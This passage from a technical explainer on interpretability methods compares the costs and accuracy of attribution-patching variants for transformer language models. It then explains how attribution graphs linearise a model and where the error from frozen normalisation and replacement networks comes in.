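| Correlation with activation patching on IOI, eight models | RelP, compared only with attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per prompt pair |
| Error for the five most important heads, models up to 9 billion parameters | Five-step second-order correction, about level with integrated gradients | 10 backward passes per head |
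| MIB leaderboard | Matryoshka attribution | A training run for each task, with 5,000 steps on an extended version of the benchmark |
| Removing and restoring components on factual sentences | Layer-wise Target Propagation | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per prompt |

Speed matters most for long prompts. On questions about paragraphs of text, Layer-wise Target Propagation took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching. None of these studies tested DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, although attribution patching already runs both prompts the rule would need.

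### Attribution graphs

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how a model's features combine to produce its answer to one prompt. The other methods approximate a nonlinear model, but an attribution graph needs no approximation because it describes a modified model in which the paths between features are linear.

The modified model replaces the feedforward layers with a separately trained network that reproduces their output from a small number of active features. It keeps the attention weights and the standard deviations in the normalisation layers fixed at the values they had on the prompt. The paths from one active feature to the next are then linear, because they contain only sums and multiplications by fixed numbers. The tangent and chord slopes are therefore the same, and a feature's contribution is its activation times the product of the weights along each path, summed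 over all paths.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and writes to the residual stream with a weight of 2. An attention head passes on half of this, normalisation divides it by 4, and a later feature reads it with a weight of 1. The contribution to the later feature's pre-activation is

$$3 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.75$$

In the modified model, doubling the first feature's activation doubles its contribution to 1.5. In the original model, the larger activation might also raise the standard deviation from 4 to 5, which would make the contribution only 1.2, and it could change the attention weight too. The score is exact for the modified model, but it predicts the effect of a change to the original only if the frozen quantities would have stayed about the same.

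Baroni and colleagues measured the error that freezing a standard deviation can cause. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the output of GPT-2 Small with the final standard deviation held fixed, and compared this estimate with the effect of actually subtracting the head's output. The average error was 49% of the average effect in GPT-2 Small and zero in the model without normalisation.

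The replacement network adds another source of error because its features never reproduce the original activations perfectly. An attribution graph can include the missing part as an error term, but nobody can interpret that term as a feature. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoders, removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those for attention and feedforward layers did less harm.

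Freezing the attention weights also leaves unexplained why a head attended to a particular token. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build a linear graph that accounts for this. They keep the model's own feedforward layers and freeze the attention weights and neuron activations, but also trace which earlier components produced the scores that determine them. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the strength of a component's connections predicted the damage from cutting them, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers.

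A large contribution in the researchers' graph did not always mean a large effect on the task. On IOI, components in GPT-2 Small's first layer received high scores on every prompt, including control prompts from which the researchers had removed the task. By contrast, the components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier patching experiments had identified were among the main contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts than on the IOI prompts. The first-layer components acted like a bias, which adds the same amount whatever the prompt. A graph for one prompt includes such constant amounts, but taking the difference from a well-matched reference cancels them.
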